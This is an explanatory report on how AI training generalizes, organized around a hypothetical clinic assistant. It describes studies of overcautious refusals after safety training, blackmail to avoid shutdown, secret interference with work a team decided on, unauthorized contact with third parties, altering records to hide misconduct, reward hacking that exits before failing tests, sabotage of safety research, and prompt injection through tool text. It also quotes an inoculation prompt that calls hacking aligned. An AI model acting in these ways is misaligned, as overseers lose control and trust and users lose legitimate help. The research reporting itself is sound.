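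In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round misaligned the model, as expected. Forty examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again.

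The safe data differed from the risky data in two ways, so the results of the researchers' own experiment fit more than one explanation. This raises doubt about Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment in GPT-4o, although they used a different model and different data. The clinic's developer should compare the lengths of the privacy and danger replies before concluding that the assistant has learned the difference between privacy and danger.

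### The stated reason for the data

Betley and colleagues' control used the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a computer security class. This changed what the code was evidence of, because providing insecure code on request fits "do what the user asks" and providing it secretly doesn't.

Researchers now use the same idea to limit the damage from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading without doing the task. A typical hack is to make a program exit before the tests it would fail have run. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack their coding tasks also became misaligned elsewhere, and sabotaged safety research. Models whose training prompts said that hacking was acceptable still hacked, but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.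 *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which instructs the model to hack whenever it can because this helps to find weak tests, and describes hacking as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

The reason seems to work mainly when it is in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that giving a model beliefs by fine-tuning it on artificial documents did not prevent misalignment from reward hacking. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which inoculation cut GPT-4.1-mini's misaligned answers from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of the behavior back. Outside emergent misalignment, inoculation can backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites tests in which inoculation made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behavior it was meant to prevent.

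Reward hacking also doesn't always generalize the same way. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with real coding tasks, it caused no broad misalignment but did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. A forecast of only "misaligned" or "not misaligned" could not have described this mixed result.

The clinic can easily supply the reason for the refusals by including its instruction to decline in every training conversation where the assistant declines to discuss medication. The refusals are then weaker evidence that the assistant is unhelpful. The instruction has to be in the conversation itself, because a general statement of policy elsewhere in the training data may do little.

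### Simple rules and the number game

A preference for simple rules would also explain some of these choices, since "be harmful" is shorter than a list of the exact circumstances in which to be harmful. Psychologists use the number game to study such preferences in people. Participants see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that follow an unstated rule, and judge whether other numbers follow it too.

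In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of example numbers that people had already judged. They compared the judgments of both with those of a Bayesian model that considers mathematical rules, such as "even numbers", and intervals, such as "20 to 30". The Bayesian model assumes that the examples are a random sample of the numbers that fit the rule, so it favors narrow rules. After 2 and 8, it favors "powers of two" over "even numbers" because there are far fewer powers of two, which makes each example more probable under that rule.

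Under that assumption, if half the people covered by "warn anyone who can act on it" at the clinic were relatives, ten warnings in a row to patients would be about a thousand times more probable under "warn the patient". A learner who took the developer's examples as a fair sample would then be right to conclude that the rule doesn't cover relatives. But fine-tuning scores only the assistant's replies, not which conversations occur, so the two rules still fit the data equally well.

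The Bayesian model matched people best when it put 90% of its prior weight on mathematical rules and 10% on intervals, and averaged over all the rules that fit the examples. The best weight for o1-mini was 100% on mathematical rules. o1-mini hardly generalized from a single example, and a version of the Bayesian model without priors or averaging matched it better. The other language models that Bazigaran and Sohn tried, including GPT-4o, generalized less than o1-mini.

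Newer models can be more decisive. In one example from *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people and models saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only 2 of 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each said yes in all ten runs, because 41 is odd like the others. Wu and colleagues interpret this as people hedging between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties", and the models committing to the first compact rule that fit.

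Hedging is reasonable here. The interval from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers and there are 50 odd numbers up to 100, so each example is twice as probable under the interval rule as under the odd-number rule, and all three together are eight times as probable. But 15 to 39 is only one of 5,050 possible intervals, so its prior should be low.

This is a single example, chosen because the models disagreed with a clear majority of people, and Wu and colleagues call it illustrative rather than representative. Yes-or-no answers from 11 people also can't show whether each person was unsure or whether different people settled on different rules. And the examples were in the prompt, so fine-tuning on them might lead a model to a different rule. But across the whole benchmark, answers varied less between repeated runs of a model than between people, 10% as much for Claude Opus and 72% as much for GPT-5.2.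 If the clinic's assistant gives the same reply to the sister's text ten times, the developer learns that it follows some rule consistently, but still doesn't know whether that rule is the intended one.

### How well anyone has predicted the choice

Broad misalignment is more likely in larger models and when the training data is closer to the tested subject, and less likely when the prompt gives an explicit harmless reason. Researchers learned most of this only after broad misalignment had surprised them. Wang and colleagues note that people naturally describe the training task with concepts such as insecure code, but would describe its effects with different ones, such as being generally evil. A developer who reads the training data can therefore miss the rule the model will learn from it.

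For three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models, only one of two training runs produced broad misalignment, although the runs used the same data and recipe and differed in their random seeds. A yes-or-no forecast based on the data and the model would have been wrong about one of the two runs. In such cases, a developer could at most predict a probability, and estimating it takes several training runs.

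Measuring a model's internal activity helps somewhat with prediction. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature sometimes rose before their tests detected any misalignment, so it can give early warning during training. Zhang and colleagues used the model's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict its fine-grained alignment scores afterward. This suggests that the model's answers to some questions are more vulnerable to fine-tuning from the start.

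Predicting the amount of unwanted behavior before any training is harder. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method that predicted a rate of 23.2% for one unintended behavior in a Qwen model, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. Simple searches of the training data for suspicious words or meanings predicted 0%. The method correctly predicted that the behavior would appear, but a developer who would tolerate a rate of 25% would have gone ahead with the fine-tuning.

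## Values trained in some settings and tested in others

If fine-tuning on bad car-repair advice can make a model harmful in general, training on good conduct in a few settings might improve its behavior in many others. Researchers have tested this by training a value or safety behavior in some settings and measuring it in settings left out of the training. The clinic's developer needs to know whether an assistant that learned to warn people in some kinds of conversation will also warn them in a kind it never trained on.

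### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI listed fifteen traits they wanted a model to have, including truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, planning for what could go wrong, and protecting the weaker party in an unequal relationship. They also chose twelve domains, such as health, law, creative writing and national security. A language model then wrote conversations that each combined one trait with one domain, along with criteria for grading the reply. In one conversation, a manager wants new software installed on 620 working warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for an important visitor. A good reply suggests a workaround or updates only a few robots.

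A model trained by reinforcement learning with these conversations as 5% of its data scored 0.607 on new conversations of the same kind. Another model, trained with the same amount of computation on standard data only, scored 0.406. The new conversations came from the same mixture as the training data, so better evidence comes from 53 evaluations that researchers had built independently of this training, on subjects such as deception, cheating at coding tasks and medical advice. The model trained on these conversations did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and there was a significant decline on three.

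The gains came more from the rewards than from the conversations used in training. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations with the trait rewards, but on none when Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

They then left out whole domains. A model whose trait conversations excluded health and science still made similar gains on health and mental-health evaluations. Another model's trait conversations were all about health, which covers at most 15 of the 180 possible trait-domain pairs. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its average gain over all 19 was 11.3 points. The largest gain they single out was on coding tasks with no honest solution, where the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. On a general test of misalignment, the gain was 3.7 points, which could easily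 be chance.

About 8% coverage would have been far too little for the image networks that had to see three-quarters of a grid. But those networks were trained from scratch and had to give the one right answer, whereas this model already knew a great deal about honesty and risk, and changing how often it acted on that knowledge was enough to raise its score.

### Where the gains shrank

The trait-trained model behaved better than the baseline but still often behaved badly. On a test of deceptive tool use, the rate of misaligned behavior fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. In a separate analysis of coding tasks with no honest solution, the two models had nearly the same rates, 49.7% and 47.3%.

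The trained model also refused more often than the baseline. Its refusal rate was 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment evaluations, 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chat, and 8.5% against 0.7% on one set of medical questions. The medical figure matters to the clinic's developer because a refusal would be a terrible reply to the sister.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on replies where neither refused. The trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.11 across all 20. The average gain was 0.20 on the seven evaluations that measured the trained traits themselves and 0.06 on the other thirteen. On a test of scheming (secretly working against the developer's rules) and a test of deception in the model's written reasoning, the difference was practically zero, so refusing more may account for much of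 the improvement on those two tests. The comparison is imperfect, though, because it excludes the conversations where the trained model judged that it should refuse.

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on real user conversations. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain was only 3.6 points. These results are probably the best guide to what a developer would see after release.

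Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that tests which look unrelated may depend on one underlying tendency, such as honesty. If so, a forecaster could measure the tendency once and predict many behaviors from it. Their data give this idea limited support. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations, the average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. When they predicted how the models would rank on each evaluation from the main factor shared by the others, the average correlation was 0.288, which is better than chance but far too low for the prediction to replace the test.

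They also tested whether the good behavior persisted under a prompt that steered the model toward careless medical advice. The prompt cut the baseline's average health score from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. The trait-trained model still responded to a prompt encouraging careful advice about as well as the baseline did.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

A developer can also intervene before a model learns to hold conversations. The text used for a model's initial training includes a great deal about AI, much of it about AI that deceives or escapes control, and the model may learn from this how an AI is expected to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was artificial documents,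 such as news articles and stories, about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two actions to choose from, one of them misaligned but tempting. Tice and colleagues had generated documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503, which came from textbooks on AI safety. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

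| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples carried over fully to the scenarios without matching documents, while the small effect of the bad examples did not. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has never read about such dilemmas doesn't learn to recognize what is wrong with the tempting option.

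The difference remained after all the models had gone through the same fine-tuning, which included safety examples. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the original training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The documents lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of two to four percentage points, and they did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model.

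The scenarios without matching documents had new content but the same two-option format and subject. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test on less similar cases. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini that had finished its original training. One trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, one on the same number about misaligned AI, and one on neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

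The three versions ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' own questions: the one trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook scenarios. The versions trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of the seven chat evaluations. Of the other two, the version trained on good documents behaved better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, while the version trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term interests. The three versions' averages did not differ significantly on tests where the model acts as an agent. The version trained on good documents was the best of the three at not falsifying logs and the worst at verifying long documents.

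On the chat evaluations, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may make AI misconduct more noticeable to the model, so that it learns good behavior faster in later training. That would mean the model learned about a topic from the documents rather than acquiring a value. The researchers say their results are preliminary and that a different mix of documents, more of them, or an earlier start might have worked better.

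Anthropic has had more success with another kind of document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts about the principles Anthropic wrote for its model Claude and on stories about AIs that live up to them. The stories were not about blackmail, but with a large enough set of texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in a test where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. In another experiment, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior.

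The two companies' experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Training on texts that explain the reasons for good conduct may carry over further than training on scenarios in which an AI makes the right choice. Or the effect may last when later training rewards the same values and fade when it rewards only correct answers. Each company also used its own models and mostly its own tests.

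An experiment by Anthropic shows that documents can influence what a model learns from examples. Researchers trained models on documents describing different values and then fine-tuned them on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model expressed preferences that fit its own documents, including in areas the examples didn't cover, such as literature and transportation. In Bayesian terms, the examples fit both values equally well, but the documents had already changed the odds between them. So besides adding conversations with relatives, the clinic's developer could try training the model on documents that explain why a warning should reach anyone who can act on it.

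### Refusals and the limits of their training

A model that learned to refuse plainly phrased harmful requests can fail to refuse when familiar elements appear in an unfamiliar combination, because its training examples may include every element but only a tiny share of their possible combinations. If nearly all the requests it learned to refuse were phrased plainly, the examples fit "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse requests that look like these" equally well, and testing on requests from the same collection can't show which rule the model learned.

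Safety training can also miss a whole type of setting. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it left the Claude 4 models prone to blackmail and sabotage in fictional tests where they acted as agents. The researchers concluded that this gap in coverage was largely responsible, after also considering whether training had accidentally rewarded the behavior. They also concluded that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what its original training text had taught it to expect of an AI.

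Kutasov and colleagues found that small changes to the training settings helped. They took their existing safety training, in which a user makes a harmful request, and added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions. The user's message stayed the same, and the tools were no use for the request. The model's behavior as an agent still improved faster than with the plain version. The effect was modest, but it came from changes that should not have affected the right answer.

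Tice and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the model that had read about well-behaved AI became slightly more misaligned after fine-tuning. The safety examples in the fine-tuning mostly covered toxic content and dangerous information, while the test scenarios covered deception and the pursuit of power.

### The same answer whatever the framing

A developer can't train a refusal on every possible framing of a request, but can train the model to ignore framing, which is the idea of *consistency training*. The model learns to give the same answer to pairs of prompts that differ only in something that shouldn't affect it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applied the method to refusals by pairing harmful requests with versions reworded to get past a refusal. Since the model already refuses the direct request, its own refusal can serve as the right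 answer to the reworded one, so nobody has to write any examples.

The simplest version records the model's answer to the plain prompt and fine-tunes it to give that answer to the altered one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, found that models trained this way tend to memorize the surface of the examples. In their alternative, a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher. The model in training, the student, writes its own answer to the altered prompt, and for each word (strictly, each fragment of text) the procedure computes

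δ = log P(word | altered prompt, student) − log P(word | plain prompt, teacher)

where both probabilities also take into account the words already written. If the student gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, δ is about 2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write that word. The student thus gets corrections on the answers it actually tends to give, which change as it learns.

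Han and colleagues trained open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters for three separate behaviors. For sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, they trained on 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice questions. One question in each pair included a claim that a wrong answer was right. On 6,000 new pairs, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after the simple version of the training and 8.1% after the new version.

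For refusals, they trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others. Both methods resisted nearly all of a fixed set of reworded requests. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, which is a harder test because the rewordings adapt to the defense. Without consistency training, the models gave way on about 97% of the test requests. With the new method they gave way on about 1% or fewer. The simple version did nearly as well on one model, but failed on roughly 12% and 4% of requests on the other two. (The paper's abstract gives a larger average failure rate for the simple version, 13%.)

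The third behavior is the closest to the clinic's, because it involves volunteering a warning. Models often know a safety fact but don't mention it when a question only touches on it. In training, the teacher saw the relevant fact in its instructions and the student did not, so the student learned to bring it up unprompted. The training and test questions came from different safety domains. The new method beat the simple one on two of three models and matched it on the third. On one model, Llama-3.1-8B, it also caused some unnecessary refusals, and the score on harmless questions from the same domains fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

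The loss of general ability depended heavily on the method. After training for refusals with the simple version, the model gpt-oss-20b got less than 10% right on each of three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the new method preserved much more of its ability. After training against sycophancy, the model lost 15 to 35 points on those tests with the simple version and about 7 or fewer with the new one. Han and colleagues tested no other abilities, such as writing code, and their method takes more computation.

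Consistency training has two limits. It can't teach a model to answer well if the model answers badly under every version of the prompt, and it requires someone to decide correctly which differences between prompts are irrelevant. The clinic's assistant should give the same urgent warning in English and Vietnamese, so pairs of translated messages would be suitable for training. But training it to treat a patient asking about his own record the same as a sister asking about it would weaken the privacy rule, even though it should tell both of them to call an ambulance in an emergency. Han and colleagues also trained each behavior separately, so their results don't show whether a model can learn to resist flattery and clever rewording together.

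### The case for broader training, and what it costs

If behavior fails where training has gaps, the obvious remedy is to fill them. A developer worried about how a model will act in rare, high-stakes situations could train it on such situations, instead of hoping that good behavior in small tasks will extend to them. Developers can broaden the training by adding new kinds of decision, such as the clinic's conversations in which several rules apply, or by putting familiar decisions in more varied surroundings, such as the same warning given to a neighbor, at night, by phone. Neither needs to take up much of the training, since Jagadeesh and colleagues used 5% of it and Tice and colleagues used 1%.

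The extra examples would probably still cover the possible combinations only thinly. A more serious objection is that if the developer trains on every worrying situation, none is left for testing how far the training generalizes. A test is evidence about untrained situations only if the model hasn't trained on situations like it.

Kutasov and colleagues tested a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved properly reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the replies in the training data also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, to about 1%. But the model did not improve on a broader automated audit that the training hadn't imitated.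 Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

The same thing seems to have happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of these dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on them. Opus 4.5 differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

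Broad training may also teach a model to recognize tests. Invented dilemmas tend to resemble one another and differ from ordinary use, so a model trained on many of them could learn to behave better whenever a conversation looks like one. OpenAI lists this as a possible side effect of training on documents about AI conduct. The evaluations in Jagadeesh and colleagues' study that drew on real conversations are a partial check. Gains were smaller there, as one would expect if some of the improvement depended on recognizing a test, though there are other possible explanations.

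A reasonable compromise is to train on one kind of situation and test on a distant one. Kutasov and colleagues built a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In the tests, the AI faces the dilemma itself and has to act. About three million tokens (fragments of text) of this advice reduced misconduct in the tests as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests, and the model also did better on the broader audit. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal, as the rate of misconduct was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's principles more closely.

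A test becomes less informative with repeated use, even if it is very different from the training data. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their data on the same dilemmas, so their best result is probably slightly inflated, and the broader audit is the more independent check. The clinic's developer could train on pairs of rules in every language and channel and set aside all twelve conversations in which three rules apply. If the assistant failed some of those, the developer would naturally add them to the training, and would then need a new kind of conversation to test whether the fix worked beyond them.

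## What models do when two trained rules conflict

The twelve conversations that the clinic's developer might set aside for testing are hard because several rules apply at once and may call for different replies. Researchers study such cases by testing models on inputs where two rules conflict.

### Four cells

The basic experiment takes two rules and presents four kinds of situation, in which neither rule applies, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. For the clinic's warning rule and its instruction about medication, the cells look like this:

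| | Instruction doesn't apply | Instruction applies |
|---|---|---|
| **No danger** | Gives the opening hours | Refers a question about pills to the phone line |
| **Danger** | Says to call an ambulance | ? |

Training usually fills the first three cells because examples of one rule at a time are easy to write. Those three replies don't determine the fourth, because "danger first", "instruction first" and "satisfy both if possible" all fit them, just as sum, "or" and exclusive-or all fit three cells of the earlier grid.

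An example in the fourth cell would help settle the conflict between these two rules. But 57 rules make 1,596 pairs, so developers also try to teach a general priority that settles many conflicts at once.

The other cells matter for testing too. If the assistant doesn't warn the sister, the instruction may have overridden the rule to warn, or the assistant may never give warnings by text. A test with the danger but without the instruction would show which.

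### Ranking the sources of instructions

The most common general priority ranks instructions by where they come from. In OpenAI's version, system messages from the company that made the model come first, then messages from the developer of the application, then the user's messages, then text that a tool such as a search engine returns. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write this as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that source i's instructions allow, then

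Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

A lower-ranking instruction therefore counts only if some reply can satisfy both it and the higher-ranking instructions already kept. If a user asks the clinic's assistant to name a drug by text, no reply satisfies both the user and the clinic, so the assistant should ignore the request. Under this procedure, the warning rule and the clinic's instruction don't really conflict over the sister's text, but the assistant has to find a reply that satisfies both. It can tell her to call an ambulance now and to ask the phone line about his medication after 8 a.m.

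*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin of the AI security company HiddenLayer, 2026) measured how well 32 model configurations follow such a ranking, using 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asks for something the system message forbids. In the others, text from a tool contains an instruction that interferes with the user's task. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction.

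| | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |
| Average without a conflict | 96.6% | 98.3% |

The last row shows that the models could nearly always do the task when nothing interfered, so most failures came from the conflict. The benchmark does not test the remaining case, where the lower-ranking instruction appears without a rule against it. A model that overlooked an instruction in a tool's text would therefore count as having followed the ranking.

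Compliance also depended on what the tool text asked for. On average, the models resisted attempts to extract information 80.3% of the time, but resisted attempts to change the form of the answer, such as its language, only 49.8% of the time. For GLM 5, the rates were 90.8% and 38.0%. A model that had learned a general rule that the user outranks the tool should resist both about equally. These models seem to have learned something narrower, perhaps that certain kinds of requests are suspicious.

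### Does a trained priority extend to new conflicts?

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI tried to teach the ranking itself. They trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a given word. For each task, a second model searched for a conflicting message that would make GPT-5-Mini fail, and a short program checked the reply. To stop GPT-5-Mini from scoring well by refusing everything, they added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusals of those requests as failures.

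The share of replies that followed the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests, some similar to the training and some not. It rose from 63.8% to 88.2% when people adapted their attacks to the model. Performance in ordinary use dropped modestly, with the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 falling from 71% to 66%.

The gains did not extend to every kind of conflict. On tests drawn from outside the training distribution, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 for conflicts between system messages and users, and from 0.83 to 0.95 for those between developers and users, but stayed at 0.86 for those between system messages and developers. A model that had learned the whole ranking should have improved on all three, while one that had learned to distrust whatever users and tools say would improve only where one of them is the lower-ranking source, as happened here. This is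 another case of training data that fit two rules, though one unchanged score is weak evidence that the model learned the narrower one.

It matters for the clinic because the sister isn't trying to override anything. The conflict between a rule the assistant learned in training and an instruction from the business that uses it most resembles the pair that didn't improve.

### Principles from the same document

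Ranking sources doesn't help when both principles come from the same source. Companies write long specifications of how their models should behave, and the principles in them can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write a request for each pair that would force a choice between the two. They then wrote versions of each request in which the user already leaned toward one side. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph saying, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

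Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favored each value. At least two models disagreed substantially in over 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in over 70,000. Zhang and colleagues chose the scenarios to be difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday requests.

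Zhang and colleagues also checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The judges were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five. All five models passed in 76.1% of a random sample of the scenarios, but in only 17.9% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another. All five failed in 1.1% and 5.1% respectively, and Zhang and colleagues found contradictory or ambiguous principles behind many of these shared failures. OpenAI trained all five to follow the same specification, so it evidently doesn't settle what a model should do in many cases where rules conflict. The judges weren't very reliable, however. Any two of them agreed on only about 70% of the answers, partly because they read the principles differently.

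How often models disagree also depends on which model writes the conflicts. ConflictScope, a tool that a different Liu and colleagues published in 2026, uses a language model to write scenarios in which values conflict, then infers from a tested model's answers which values it puts first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 wrote the original scenarios. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports that when Qwen-3.6-27B wrote them instead, the tested models agreed with one another less often, although each still favored one side just as clearly.

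### One rule among 57

Developers often use a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether a reply breaks a rule, to reward good replies in training or to grade tests. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) checked whether judge models reach the same verdict when they see rules together as when they see them one at a time. They gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's specification. A reply that breaks any one rule breaks the set, so a judge contradicts itself if it says a reply breaks a single rule but not the whole list.

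The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the judge, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. The judge was nearly always more lenient when it saw the whole list. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules. Liao and colleagues name "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" among the affected rules, and OpenAI's specification puts that rule in its highest category.

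When a judge had to give its verdict on each rule before its overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched its verdicts on the individual rules. The judges could combine their own verdicts correctly, so the inconsistency came from interpreting a rule differently when it appeared alongside other rules.

It isn't clear which reading is right. "Be thorough but efficient" and "Be concise and conversational" pull against each other, so a sensible reader of the whole list would excuse some apparent violations of a single rule. A judge that sees only one rule may also be too quick to find a violation. If it raised a false alarm 1% of the time, 57 separate verdicts would include at least one false alarm 44% of the time. Liao and colleagues found nearly the same inconsistency when they took the majority of five verdicts per rule, so random false alarms are an unlikely cause, but the judge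 could still be consistently too strict.

They then trained Gemma-4-31B to make its verdict on the whole list agree with its verdicts on the separate rules. On new conversations, its inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole list but only 3.7% of those on single rules. The same recipe also made the smaller Qwen3-8B much more consistent, but that model began finding a violation of the whole list in almost every conversation, a problem that a consistency score alone would not have revealed. The reward probably allowed this because checking 57 rules separately usually turns up at least one violation, so a model that always finds a violation of the whole list will usually be consistent.

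Rewriting the rules also made responses more consistent. Liao and colleagues had a language model revise the list to make it less ambiguous. With each of the two best versions, about a fifth of the conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4% went the other way. Both versions added a statement about which rules come first, but one put the safety and legal rules above all the others, while the other put the user's explicit instructions above the safety and legal rules. Both got a perfect score on a check of whether they kept the original intent, and Liao and colleagues considered both valid readings of the original list. This is probably the clearest evidence that a list of rules doesn't by itself establish which rules take priority.

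### Goals against harm

A model's assigned goal can also conflict with a rule against causing harm. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage when the simulation made these necessary to achieve their goals. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs, the highest rate among the five models compared. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' caveat that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", while real deployments usually offer other ways out. The rates therefore show what a model chooses when it has only two options, but are weak evidence of how often it would make that choice in normal use.

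Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 gets a perfect score on this evaluation, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. But a test is less informative once a company has trained on material similar to it, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used new simulations, each with 20 runs per model. In one, a model objects to work its team has decided to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common, ranging from 2 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 for Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned in 12 runs that the situation might be a test, so its behavior elsewhere could differ.

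In another simulation, a user asks for help that would conceal financial misconduct. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Opus 4.8 in one and Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-5.5 helped the user in some runs, refused in another, and in another contacted the people he was misleading, without his permission. OpenAI's specification resolves this case by requiring the model to refuse without acting as an enforcer. So a developer can specify which rule takes priority without the model reliably learning it.

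Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these rates, because they searched for failures and developed each simulation using particular models. The failures occurred in simulations, though a few deployed agents have also caused real incidents.

### Priority, wording or chance

When two rules conflict, a model may follow one over the other because training gave that rule priority, because of how the prompt was phrased, or by chance. A learned priority should hold when the prompt is rephrased or rerun, and should extend to new conflicts of the same kind. It is the natural explanation for Opus 4.6's perfect score against instructions in tool text across six kinds of requirement.

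Wording matters a great deal for weaker models. McCauley and colleagues took some plainly stated system rules and added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override them. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%, and Qwen 3 235B's rose from 33.1% to 70.6%. GPT 5.4 had little room to improve on its 98.4%. For tool text, a detailed warning raised Grok 4.20's compliance from 31.0% to 88.9% but did nothing for Qwen, which stayed at about 5%. The added clauses did more than rephrase the rules, because they in effect supplied the missing priority by telling the model which instruction should prevail.

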